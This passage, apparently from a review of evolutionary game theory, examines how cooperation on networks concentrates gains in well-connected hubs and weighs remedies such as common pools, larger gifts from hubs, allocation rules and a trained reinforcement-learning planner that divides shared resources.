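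Wealth and links can concentrate even without cooperation. *Wealth distribution on a dynamic complex network* (Kohlrausch and Gonçalves, 2023) models connected members who exchange a fixed stock of wealth, and whose wealth affects how their links change. If nothing protects the poorer side in an exchange, a few members end up with the wealth and the links. Weak protection favours the middle and upper classes and leads to hubs, while strong protection produces an egalitarian society.

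Abián and colleagues leave out endowments, so inequality in their simulation comes only from how many partners members have and how everyone behaves. Whether a member cooperates depends on its disposition and on how the partner has treated it. If the two count equally, a member with a disposition of 0.5 whose partner has cooperated in 8 of 10 encounters cooperates with a probability of about 0.64. Each member also has a target number of partners, which is higher for more sociable members. Members look for new links while below their target and may cut links once they exceed 80 percent of it, most often starting with partners who have defected.

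For populations of 100 in which disposition and experience counted equally, the results after 300 turns were:

| Population | Average total payoff | Members with a negative payoff | Correlation between sociability and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually agreeable | 903 | 0% | 0.93 |
| Typical | 330 | 0% | 0.66 |
| Unusually disagreeable | −382 | 100% | −0.74 |

Having more partners raises a member's payoff when most members cooperate and lowers it when most defect. In the last row, everyone would have done better alone, with a payoff of 0. But the rules make members keep looking for partners until they reach their target, even if every link lowers their payoff, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if members could leave whenever they were losing.

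How members responded to past treatment also affected their payoffs. Among populations with a positive average payoff, 1.5 percent of members had a negative payoff when everyone relied only on experience with each partner, compared with 11.8 percent when everyone relied only on disposition. Payoffs were also more equal when members relied on experience, with a normalised Gini coefficient of 0.27 rather than 0.43. Reciprocity protects members here because their losses come from defecting partners, unlike the losses of peripheral nodes on a star with ff-goods.

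### Inequality from links and inequality from endowments

Two of the experiments varied how freely people could choose their neighbours, with opposite effects on inequality. The Gini coefficient fell when people who started equal could change links, but rose when people with unequal endowments and productivity could choose partners. The starting conditions probably account for much of the difference. A defector can become a more attractive neighbour by cooperating, but as Stallen and colleagues point out, people with few resources cannot make themselves attractive this way, however willing they are. The games also differed in that people in the first experiment could gain any number of neighbours, while those in the second always had one.

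Degree can still matter as much as endowments. In Melamed and colleagues' experiment, a link on which both sides gave the maximum in all 19 rounds would earn each side 950 units if gifts were simply doubled. Losing one such link at the start would cost a participant almost as much as starting with no endowment. Wealth productivity connects the two sources of inequality, because a large endowment attracts links, which then bring in more wealth. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to assign endowments and numbers of neighbours independently before letting people change their links.

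Large hubs had little chance to form in any of these experiments, whose groups averaged at most 27 members, or in the simulation by Abián and colleagues, which caps the number of partners. Tsvetkova re-analysed nine other experiments and found that when participants could choose their partners, information about others' past behaviour increased the inequality of payoffs in only 10 of 23 comparisons. But most participants in these experiments also had similar numbers of partners, and Tsvetkova warns that the result may not hold in markets, where a seller with a good reputation can keep attracting buyers.

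## Common pools and larger contributions by hubs

Members who cannot choose their neighbours need some other protection from harmful cooperation. For ff-goods, McAvoy and colleagues analyse two remedies that leave every link in place. In one, all cooperators put part of their gift into a pool that the whole population shares. In the other, hubs give more than other members.

### A pool for the whole population

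Suppose that a cooperator still pays c for a gift worth b, but puts a fraction θ (theta) of the gift into a common pool and divides the rest among its neighbours. All N members then share the pool equally. When everyone cooperates, the pool contains Nθb, so each member draws θb from it. A member with neighbour sum S also receives (1 − θ)bS from its neighbours, which gives it a payoff of

u = θb + (1 − θ)bS − c.

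Neighbour sums average 1 across the population, so the average payoff is b − c for any θ. The pool moves members' payoffs towards that average and multiplies the gap between any two of them by 1 − θ.

Nobody loses if the member with the smallest neighbour sum, S_min, at least breaks even. Setting its payoff to zero and solving for θ gives

smallest sufficient θ = (c/b − S_min) / (1 − S_min).

This value is zero or less once b/c reaches the no-harm ratio, since nobody then needs protection. If b is smaller than c, the value exceeds 1, so no pool is large enough. Sharing cannot make everyone gain when the members lose in total.

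On a star of 100 members with b = 2 and c = 1, a peripheral node has a neighbour sum of 1/99, and the smallest sufficient θ is 0.495. The table shows payoffs under universal cooperation, with the critical ratio under pairwise comparison and weak selection:

| θ | Hub | Each peripheral node | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 197 | −0.98 | 0.06 |
| 0.495 | 100 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
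| 0.9 | 20.6 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

At 0.495, the 99 peripheral nodes break even and the hub receives the population's entire gain of 100 units. Preventing losses at the peripheral nodes therefore requires a much smaller pool than removing the inequality.

### What the pool costs in cooperation

The pool gives cooperators and defectors the same amount, so it cancels out when two members compare payoffs. Only the (1 − θ)b that goes to neighbours affects who copies whom, but cooperators still give up the full c. The critical ratio therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − θ).

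At θ = 0.495 that factor is 1.98, so the critical ratio roughly doubles. This hardly matters on the star of 100, because the benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 is still far above the critical ratio of 0.12. Selection still favours cooperation until θ reaches about 0.97, where the hub earns about 7 and each peripheral node 0.94, and opposes it beyond that. Under full pooling (θ = 1), a cooperator always earns c less than a defector.

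The increase matters more on networks where the critical ratio is high to begin with. Putting the smallest sufficient θ into the selection condition shows that a pool can make cooperation both harmless and favoured if

b/c > 1 + (1 − S_min) × (critical ratio without a pool).

A pool just large enough to protect everyone thus raises the required ratio by less than 1. For three networks from earlier sections, the formula gives:

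| Network | Critical ratio without a pool | No-harm ratio without a pool | Harmless and favoured with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star of 100, pairwise comparison | 0.06 | 99 | 1.06 |
| Rich club of 106, pairwise comparison | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.1 |
| 379 scientists, imitation updating | 2.57 | 34 | 3.5 |

Among the scientists, a gift worth 3.5 times its cost would be enough if each of them contributed about 26 percent of it to the pool. In the rich club, over a narrow range of b/c, a pool large enough to protect the periphery stops selection from favouring cooperation. At b/c = 4, for example, protecting the periphery takes a θ of about 0.20, which raises the critical ratio to 4.15.

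The same reasoning holds for stronger selection under pairwise comparison, because equal payments cancel at any intensity. In the star of 500 with b = 2 and θ = 0.95, each cooperator gives its neighbours only 0.1 in total, so strategies spread exactly as they did with b = 0.1 and no pool, and selection can still favour cooperation. But when everyone cooperates, the hub earns about 51 and each peripheral node earns 0.90 instead of losing nearly 1.

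### Hubs that give more

A rich club can also protect its periphery if the m central members give larger gifts. Let each of them pay sc for a gift worth sb, while the n peripheral members continue to pay c for a gift worth b. When everyone cooperates, the payoffs are:

- central member: nb/m + (m − 1)sb/(m + n − 1) − sc
- peripheral member: msb/(m + n − 1) − c

Peripheral members break even only if s is at least (c/b)(m + n − 1)/m, which grows in proportion to n/m when n is large. If s grew faster than n/m, central members would eventually lose, because their main income, nb/m, grows only in proportion to n/m. In a large club, nobody loses if s lies between (c/b)(n/m) and (b/c)(n/m), which is possible only if b is at least c.

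McAvoy and colleagues choose the middle value, s = n/m. A central member then gives each neighbour about b/m at a cost of about c/m. Peripheral members, who divide a gift worth b among m neighbours, already give b/m to each at a cost of c/m. Every member now bears the same cost per neighbour and gives each neighbour the same benefit, which makes this a pp-good. This removes the harm as long as b exceeds c, but hubs no longer bear a single cost regardless of how many neighbours they have, which is what made ff-goods spread so easily.

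For the club with six central and 100 peripheral members, with b = 2 and c = 1, the match with a pp-good is exact at s = 105/6 = 17.5. The formulas for payoffs and selection give:

| Gifts from each central member | Central member's payoff | Peripheral member's payoff | Critical ratio, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4 | −0.89 | 3.3 |
| 8.75 | 25.4 | 0 | 18.7 |
| 17.5 | 17.5 | 1 | 42.5 |

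McAvoy and colleagues describe a choice between two outcomes. If everyone gives the same amount, cooperation evolves easily but enriches the well-connected at everyone else's expense. If the well-connected return to each neighbour what it contributed, selection opposes cooperation, and the population spends more time in universal defection, where nobody gains anything.

The choice is less stark if hubs give only as much as the periphery needs to break even. This amount falls as the good becomes more valuable, and in the club of 106, selection favours cooperation with hubs giving this amount once b/c exceeds about 6.4. On the star of 100 with b = 2, the hub would have to give 49.5 gifts, which raises the critical ratio to only 1.6, so selection still favours cooperation. In the rich club, however, giving 17.5 gifts makes harmless cooperation harder to establish than no remedy does, because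 it requires a ratio of 42.5, whereas the original ff-good harms nobody above 17.5.

The common pool needs the lowest ratio in both networks. It reduces the hub's income by diverting what peripheral members would have sent to the hub, but it doesn't raise the hub's costs. A cooperating hub can therefore still earn more than its neighbours while cooperation is spreading.

### Why members would stop paying in

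Both remedies assume that cooperators follow the new rule. If some members of a pooling population still incur the cost c but give everything to their neighbours, they lose nothing, because they still receive benefits from the pool. Compared with the others, they supply their neighbours with an extra ff-good worth θb at no extra cost. Under pairwise comparison and weak selection, this behaviour spreads on every network where ff-goods can spread. On the star of 100, the payoffs of the peripheral nodes would eventually return to −0.98.

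Larger gifts from hubs are no more stable than a common pool. On a star or in a rich club, a hub's extra gifts reduce its own payoff and help the neighbours it competes with, so selection favours hubs that give the ordinary amount, however large b is. Either remedy therefore needs someone who can make members contribute, and enforcement also takes resources.

### What it costs to run a pool

If administration uses up a fraction f of the pool, each member draws (1 − f)θb instead of θb. On the star of 100 with b = 2 and c = 1, a loss of 20 percent raises the smallest θ at which the peripheral nodes break even from 0.495 to 0.62. The hub's payoff then falls from 100 to about 75, because administration uses the other 25 units. If half of the pool is lost, the peripheral nodes break even only at θ = 1, where the whole gain is lost and selection opposes cooperation. In general, no pool can protect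 everyone if f exceeds 1 − c/b.

The same problem arises in research on incentives. In *Cooperation versus social welfare*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) review mechanisms and interventions that promote cooperation and note that these often impose costs on individuals or institutions. They argue that, because of these hidden costs, more cooperation can fail to increase social welfare, and that interventions should aim primarily at welfare.

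*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) defines social welfare as the population's total payoff minus an outside institution's spending on incentives. In the donation game, each cooperator adds b − c to the total payoff. Let a be what a recipient gains for each unit the institution spends. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, a reward must be worth at least c to make cooperation worthwhile, so the institution must spend at least c/a per cooperator. At that minimum, each rewarded cooperator adds b − c/a to welfare. With b = 2 and c = 1, this is positive only if more than half of the spending reaches the recipient. At a = 0.4, an institution could bring about universal cooperation and still reduce welfare by 0.5 units per member.

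The aims can also diverge when no money is wasted. Nguyen and colleagues simulated 10,000 members on a square lattice who copied their most successful neighbour, while an institution rewarded cooperators that had few cooperating neighbours. Among the rewards that produced more than 90 percent cooperation, one of about 2.6 per cooperator cost the institution least, but one of about 3.0 gave the highest welfare. A reward worth as much to the recipient as it costs the institution cancels out of total welfare, so a more expensive scheme can be better if it produces more cooperation.

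In other cases, spending as little as possible is also best for welfare. For example, when selection is weak and rewards cost more than they are worth, welfare falls as rewards rise. With stronger selection, small rewards can use up money without changing behaviour. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward that maximises welfare is either zero or close to a simple target value. In the earlier paper, the corresponding value is the reward that exactly offsets a cooperator's disadvantage.

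The institution in these models has an outside budget, but a pool has to raise its own money. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) models a government that taxes everyone's income to pay cooperators a bonus. Members play a Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen partners, in which two cooperators earn 3 each and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5. The government recognises each member's strategy correctly with probability p, so it pays some defectors the bonus and misses some cooperators.

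If everyone cooperates and plays four games per round, each earns 12 from the games, and the bonus has to be 8/(2p − 1) to make defection unattractive. Their budget equation gives an income tax of 40 percent if the government never makes a mistake and 50 percent if it is right three times out of four. These rates leave out administration, so Vaccario and colleagues add a cost for identifying cooperators, which rises with accuracy, and a cost for repairing damage by defectors. They find that perfect cooperation is impossible with these costs, but a government can keep cooperation high by adjusting its accuracy to the current level of cooperation.

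The common pool of McAvoy and colleagues would be simpler to administer in one respect. It pays everyone, so its administrators would not have to identify the cooperators before paying out. They would still have to check that members pay in.

None of these incentive models includes hubs, and their measure of welfare, the total payoff, does not reflect the harm that hubs can cause. On the star of 100 with b = 2 and c = 1, universal cooperation yields a total of 100 units whether 99 members lose or nobody does. A pool with no administrative losses leaves that total unchanged, and one that loses 20 percent to administration lowers it to 75. If everyone would cooperate with or without a pool, maximising total welfare means rejecting the second pool, even though it lifts 99 members out of a loss. Justifying that pool requires giving some weight to how the total is divided.

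### The tyranny of structurelessness

McAvoy and colleagues connect their results to Jo Freeman's essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness". They suggest that if the links in the model represent informal social ties within a group, harmful cooperation can be an example of the tyranny in Freeman's title, because a group without formal governance can leave some or many of its members worse off. They conclude that societies need mechanisms to redistribute wealth to remain stable and benefit from cooperation.

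An informal network cannot move benefits between people who are not linked. On the star, peripheral nodes are connected only through the hub, which passes on only its own gift. A common pool reaches all members directly, but somebody has to set θ, collect the contributions and deal with those who give only to their neighbours. Peripheral nodes in the model can do none of this. They can only choose whether to copy the hub, and they cannot agree on a different rule, even though they outnumber the hub by 99 to one on the star of 100.

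The comparison with Freeman has limits. "Tyranny" suggests that somebody is exercising power, but the hub in this model makes no decisions for others, gives exactly as much as they do, and becomes rich because of its position in the network. Formal organisation is also not enough to prevent the harm, since corporate hierarchies have plenty of formal rules and can still be rich clubs. Protecting the periphery requires a specific rule that sends part of each gift beyond the giver's own neighbours, and someone able to enforce it against the hubs, who lose most from it. On the star of 100, the hub loses 97 of its 197 units under a pool that only just protects everyone.

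## Allocation rules and the conflict between equality and cooperation

An allocation rule fixes each member's share of what neighbours produce together. Most of the public goods games described so far divide each pool equally, but a rule can also favour members with many neighbours, members with few, or members who contributed more. Like the common pool with its fraction θ, an allocation rule leaves every link in place but changes who gains from cooperation and whose strategy spreads.

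### Larger shares for the best-connected

According to research reviewed by Perc and colleagues in 2013, cooperation does best when the best-connected members receive the largest shares. This is consistent with other games, in which rich hubs spread cooperation.

Members can also create unequal payoffs by choosing where to contribute. In *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games* (2017), Meloni, Xia and Moreno let members put more into the groups that had paid them well in earlier rounds. Payoffs came to follow a Pareto distribution, although no rule favoured hubs. Members who counted as cooperators could put so little into a group that they effectively defected there.

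### The 2026 study in Nature

*Cooperation conflicts with equality when allocating public goods*, by Sheng, Su, McAvoy, Wang and Plotkin (Nature, 2026), is mainly about how gains are divided. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, describes it as a theoretical analysis showing that cooperation tends to benefit the better connected. The allocation rule affects both how willing people are to cooperate and how unequal their gains become. Plotkin says that a society's way of dividing collective gains "can boost cooperation precisely by concentrating wealth", and that policymakers therefore have to weigh cooperation against the resulting inequality. Nature published an *Author Correction* to the paper on 10 August 2026.

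The team adapted mathematics developed to describe the spread of genes. Plotkin says their approach is new because it takes cooperation as a starting point and asks how it distributes welfare once it is established. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak had asked a similar question in 2020 about gifts between neighbours.

The five-member star shows how the conflict can arise, although it is not an example from the study. Suppose again that each member divides 1 unit among its own pool and its neighbours' pools, and that every pool multiplies its contents by r. When everyone cooperates, each peripheral node's pool contains 0.7 units before multiplication, and the hub's pool contains 2.2. Let q be the hub's share of each peripheral node's pool and Q its share of its own pool. The peripheral nodes split the rest of the hub's pool equally.

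The selection condition for pairwise comparison and weak selection still applies, because each cooperator adds a fixed amount to each member's payoff. It gives a critical multiplier, the value of r above which selection favours cooperators:

r* = 4.4 / (0.45 + 1.5q + 1.05Q).

Raising either of the hub's shares lowers the critical multiplier and reduces the peripheral nodes' payoffs. The table compares four rules at r = 2.2. In it, k is a member's degree, and the no-harm multiplier is the value of r at which nobody loses when everyone cooperates.

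| How members divide each pool | Hub's payoff | Each peripheral node's payoff | Critical multiplier | No-harm multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to 1/k | 0.52 | 1.37 | 5.42 | 1.45 |
| Equally | 3.05 | 0.74 | 3.12 | 1.27 |
| In proportion to k | 6.35 | −0.09 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| Everything to the hub | 10 | −1 | 1.47 | None |

At this multiplier, equal division would make everyone better off, but selection acts against cooperation. Under division in proportion to degree, cooperation spreads, but the peripheral nodes lose slightly. The total gain is 6 units under every rule.

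Full equality is even harder to combine with cooperation. Among rules that treat the four peripheral nodes alike and give all five members the same payoff, the lowest critical multiplier is about 4.46. Equal division within each pool has a lower critical multiplier because it leaves the hub richer than the other members.

### Giving to one chosen neighbour

Donors can also decide individually who receives their gifts. For their model with one permanent recipient per cooperator, Meng and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to find the choices with the lowest critical ratio under death-birth updating. A simple rule came close to the best result. Members with fewer than

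N/(4ξ), where ξ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩²,

neighbours give to their best-connected neighbour, and everyone else gives to their least-connected one. The symbol ξ (xi) compares the average of the squared degrees with the square of the average degree. It equals 1 on a regular network and rises as degrees become more unequal.

The rule gives cooperating hubs many donors, so their neighbours copy them. It also prevents hubs from helping one another. If a cooperating hub gave to a defecting hub, it would enrich a competitor, which could then convert the cooperating hub to defection and break up the cooperators around it. Giving to a poorly connected neighbour carries less of this risk.

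Meng and colleagues found that wealth accumulated in the hubs of sparse networks but spread to less connected members in dense ones. On a scale-free network of 100 members with an average degree of 6, only 7 percent of members were above the threshold, so nearly everyone gave to a hub. In denser networks, up to 95 percent were above it and gave to their least-connected neighbour.

Even in dense networks, the rule rarely protects everyone. If each of N members gives one whole gift, there are only N gifts to go around, so whenever somebody receives two, somebody else receives none and loses c, however large b is. When b exceeds c, either everyone receives exactly one gift and earns b − c, or at least one member loses. On a ring, everyone could give to the next member clockwise, but on a star all the peripheral nodes have to give to the hub.

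In the rich club with six central and 100 peripheral members, suppose that b = 2 and c = 1, and that the six central members choose six different peripheral recipients. Those recipients gain 1 each, and the other 94 peripheral members lose 1 each. The average central member earns about 32.3, almost the same as with ff-goods. If a gift were worth 17.5 times its cost, every peripheral member would break even with ff-goods, but here 94 of them would still lose everything they gave.

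Meng and colleagues also let members choose several recipients, at a cost of c for each. This lowered the critical ratio further in some cases. Poorly connected members then tended to have more recipients, while hubs usually kept one. A peripheral member with two recipients incurs a cost of 2c and a hub with one recipient incurs c, so the best arrangement for cooperation can place the larger burden on members with fewer donors.

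### Who should hold the resources

An alternative is to divide the resources that members have available to contribute, before they produce anything. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, analysed this in a repeated public goods game without a network. Members differ in productivity, meaning how much each unit they contribute becomes. If n members have equal endowments, full cooperation can last only if the continuation probability λ is at least

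(n − r_n)/(R − r_n),

where r_n is the lowest productivity and R is the sum of all productivities. The least productive member sets the limit because it gets back the smallest part of its own contribution.

For cooperation to last between two members with productivities of 1.7 and 1.3, λ has to be at least 0.41. Giving the more productive member 57 percent of the endowment lowers this to 0.31, because the other member has less to gain by withholding and more to lose if its partner stops contributing. But if the more productive member holds over 81 percent, cooperation cannot last however likely another round is, because the other member contributes too little to make it worthwhile for the more productive one to keep cooperating.

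The best division also depends on the aim. Huebner (2024) compares endowments that keep full cooperation possible under the most adverse conditions with endowments that maximise the group's welfare. Both give more to productive members, but the first are less unequal. In the two-member example, the most resilient division gives the more productive member 57 percent. If λ is 0.6, welfare is highest when that member receives 72 percent, the largest share at which both would still cooperate.

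Experiments with pairs of people also suggest that the type of inequality matters. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, participants contributed about 70 percent of their endowments both when they were equal in every respect and when the more productive partner had the larger endowment. They contributed about 55 percent when the less productive partner had the larger endowment. The total gain was largest when the more productive partner had more to contribute.

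A member's position in a network can have a similar effect to its productivity. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (2025), by Li, Wu and Su, examines how to allocate resources among members of overlapping groups and how members should use them. The five-member star shows why equal resources can be an obstacle. Suppose that the members divide each pool equally, that r = 2, and that everyone stops contributing for good once anyone withholds:

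| | Everyone starts with 1 unit | Hub starts with 2.5, others with 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest λ at which cooperation lasts | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Hub's holdings after one round of full contributions | 3.68 | 3.95 |
| Each peripheral node's holdings | 1.58 | 1.51 |

With equal resources, the peripheral nodes are the first to defect. A peripheral node that withholds gains 0.88 in that round instead of 0.58, while the hub would gain only 2.80 instead of 2.68. Moving resources to the hub gives the peripheral nodes more to lose if cooperation ends. This halves the required λ, and each peripheral node loses only 0.07 units because the hub's larger contributions return most of what it gave up. However, the peripheral nodes bear the risk that cooperation fails anyway, which would leave each with 0.625 units instead of 1.

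### Equal and proportional division of a shared resource

In all these examples, a member who earns little in one round can still contribute in the next. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* drops this assumption. In its simulations of 50 members with an average degree of 4, a cooperator with k neighbours must contribute k + 1 units plus half of anything it holds above that. Each pool grows by 50 percent, up to a limit that rises with the number of cooperators. Members also use up at least k units per round, and those left with fewer than k + 1 cannot cooperate.

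Two familiar ways of dividing the pools failed for different reasons, and a computer program trained to divide them did better:

| How the pools are divided | Share of cooperators | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | Nearly 0 | Near 0 on most networks, because almost everyone has nothing |
| In proportion to contributions | About 0.5 | About 0.65 |
| By the trained program, on scale-free networks | Nearly 1 | About 0.3 |

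Equal division fails in the model because defectors end up with more than cooperators, who then copy them. Members start with 20 units, and a cooperator with four neighbours contributes 12.5. If its neighbours also have four neighbours each, it gets back only 3.75 units of its contribution. A defector with equally generous neighbours is therefore 8.75 units ahead. The simulation uses the Fermi function with a noise of 1, so a cooperator that compares itself with such a defector copies it more than 99.9 percent of the time.

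Under proportional division, the same cooperator gets back 18.75 units for the 12.5 it puts in, as long as the pools are below their limit. A defector receives nothing but must still cover its consumption. With four neighbours, its 20 units shrink to 15.2, 10.6, 6.3 and 2.2 over four rounds, after which it can no longer cooperate. Half of the members start as defectors, and those who don't copy a cooperator before their units run too low lose the chance to switch.

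If half of a population has nothing and the other half shares everything equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.5. For it to reach 0.65, the Gini coefficient among those who still have resources would have to be about 0.3. Exclusion would therefore contribute more to inequality than the differences among the remaining cooperators.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) found similar failures with people in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. In one experiment, 40 groups played under each of three rules: equal division, proportional division and a mixture of the two. Under equal division, people usually stopped returning resources, and the pool ran out. Under proportional division, several players typically dropped out early, sometimes leaving a single player to sustain the pool. These groups had no hubs, so both failures can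 occur without some members having more connections than others.

### What a trained planner does differently

The program in the network study acts as a planner that decides how to divide each pool but not who cooperates. It learns by trial and error, and the researchers rewarded it only for raising the members' average resources in the next round. The equality it produced, measured by a low Gini coefficient, is therefore a by-product that other settings might not reproduce.

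A Gini coefficient of about 0.3 is close to what differences in degree alone produce, which is 0.312 on a large scale-free network and 0.284 in the study's simulations with 50 members. The planner therefore kept cooperation going without adding much inequality, but it did not remove the hubs' advantage. Under full cooperation and equal division, each pool pays every member 50 units per round, so hubs earn more because they belong to more pools. By the study's formula, a hub with 19 neighbours ends up with about 1,767 units, and a member with two neighbours ends up with about 267.

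To understand the planner, the researchers approximated its decisions with a simpler rule. It mixes equal division, proportional division and an extra share for the member at the centre of the pool, and the mixture depends on that member's degree and on the average resources of everyone in the pool:

- **Central member with two neighbours:** When average resources are between about 67 and 253 units, the central member receives 47 percent of the pool before the rest is divided, mostly in proportion to contributions. If all three members contributed equally, it gets about 65 percent in total.
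- **Three to six neighbours:** The rule divides almost everything in proportion to contributions, with a small equal part when resources are low.
- **Seven or more neighbours:** The equal part is larger and reaches 32 percent at one of the higher resource levels.

Compared with equal division, the planner gave more to poorly connected members and less to hubs. This is the opposite of the older finding that larger shares for hubs help cooperation. Much of the difference probably arises because poorly connected members in this setting need resources to cooperate at all, and because contributors get a larger return than defectors whatever their degree.

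The simpler rule was also more reliable than the planner it came from. The researchers tested both on new networks for 20,000 rounds, a hundred times as long as the training episodes. On two of the four types of network, cooperation under the original planner rose at first and then declined, while inequality increased. The simpler rule kept cooperation high on all four, with a Gini coefficient of 0.28 on scale-free networks. A version that ignored degree worked well on regular networks but did worse on the others.

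Training also depended on hand-designed rules. Without them, the program failed to bring cooperation above 90 percent in all eight attempts. It succeeded in seven of eight when it imitated three such rules during the first half of training. One of these rules, based on the work of Koster and colleagues, mixed equal and proportional division.

### When the conflict disappears

The conflict between equality and cooperation depends on the allocation rule. It arises on the five-member star because shares depend only on position, so a defector receives as much from each pool as a cooperator in the same place. If members instead share each pool in proportion to their contributions, a cooperator who contributes 1 unit in total gets back r, whatever its degree, and a defector gets nothing. Cooperating is then better than defecting whenever r exceeds 1. When everyone cooperates, all five members earn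 r − 1, which is 1.2 at r = 2.2.

This solution requires somebody to measure contributions and exclude those who make none, which is often impossible with public goods. Penn Today mentions climate policy and credit for scientific papers as applications of the 2026 study. Coauthors can divide credit at least roughly according to who did the work, but nobody can withhold a more stable climate from a country that did not cut its emissions.

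Proportional division also worked badly in the common-pool study, even though the program could observe every contribution. The poor results came from two further assumptions, that members who ran out of resources could never cooperate again and that richer cooperators contributed more and therefore received more. Where poverty is easier to escape and contributions don't grow with wealth, proportional division should create much less inequality.

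Equal division does not always fail. Wang and Su found that public goods games can support cooperation on almost all networks under weak selection if the multiplier is high enough. In the common-pool study, the multiplier was only 1.5, well below the average pool size of five members, and selection was strong, with payoff differences almost completely determining who copied whom.

*Reward inequity can promote both public goods production and free riding* (2026) models behaviour such as collective hunting. It predicts that unequal rewards lead some individuals to contribute more and others less, because they compete for the rewards. Concentrating gains can therefore produce a few large contributors and many free riders. In the model, higher rewards also increase contributions only up to a point.

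The common-pool study also leaves out the conflict that ff-goods create, where universal cooperation leaves peripheral members worse off than if nobody cooperated. If everyone defects in the study's model, consumption eventually uses up all resources, so even the poorest member is better off under full cooperation. The planner had to keep members solvent and willing to contribute, but it did not have to resolve this conflict. Testing whether a trained planner can do so would require a network where peripheral members earn more under universal defection than under universal cooperation, and a planner rewarded for their payoffs as well as for the average.
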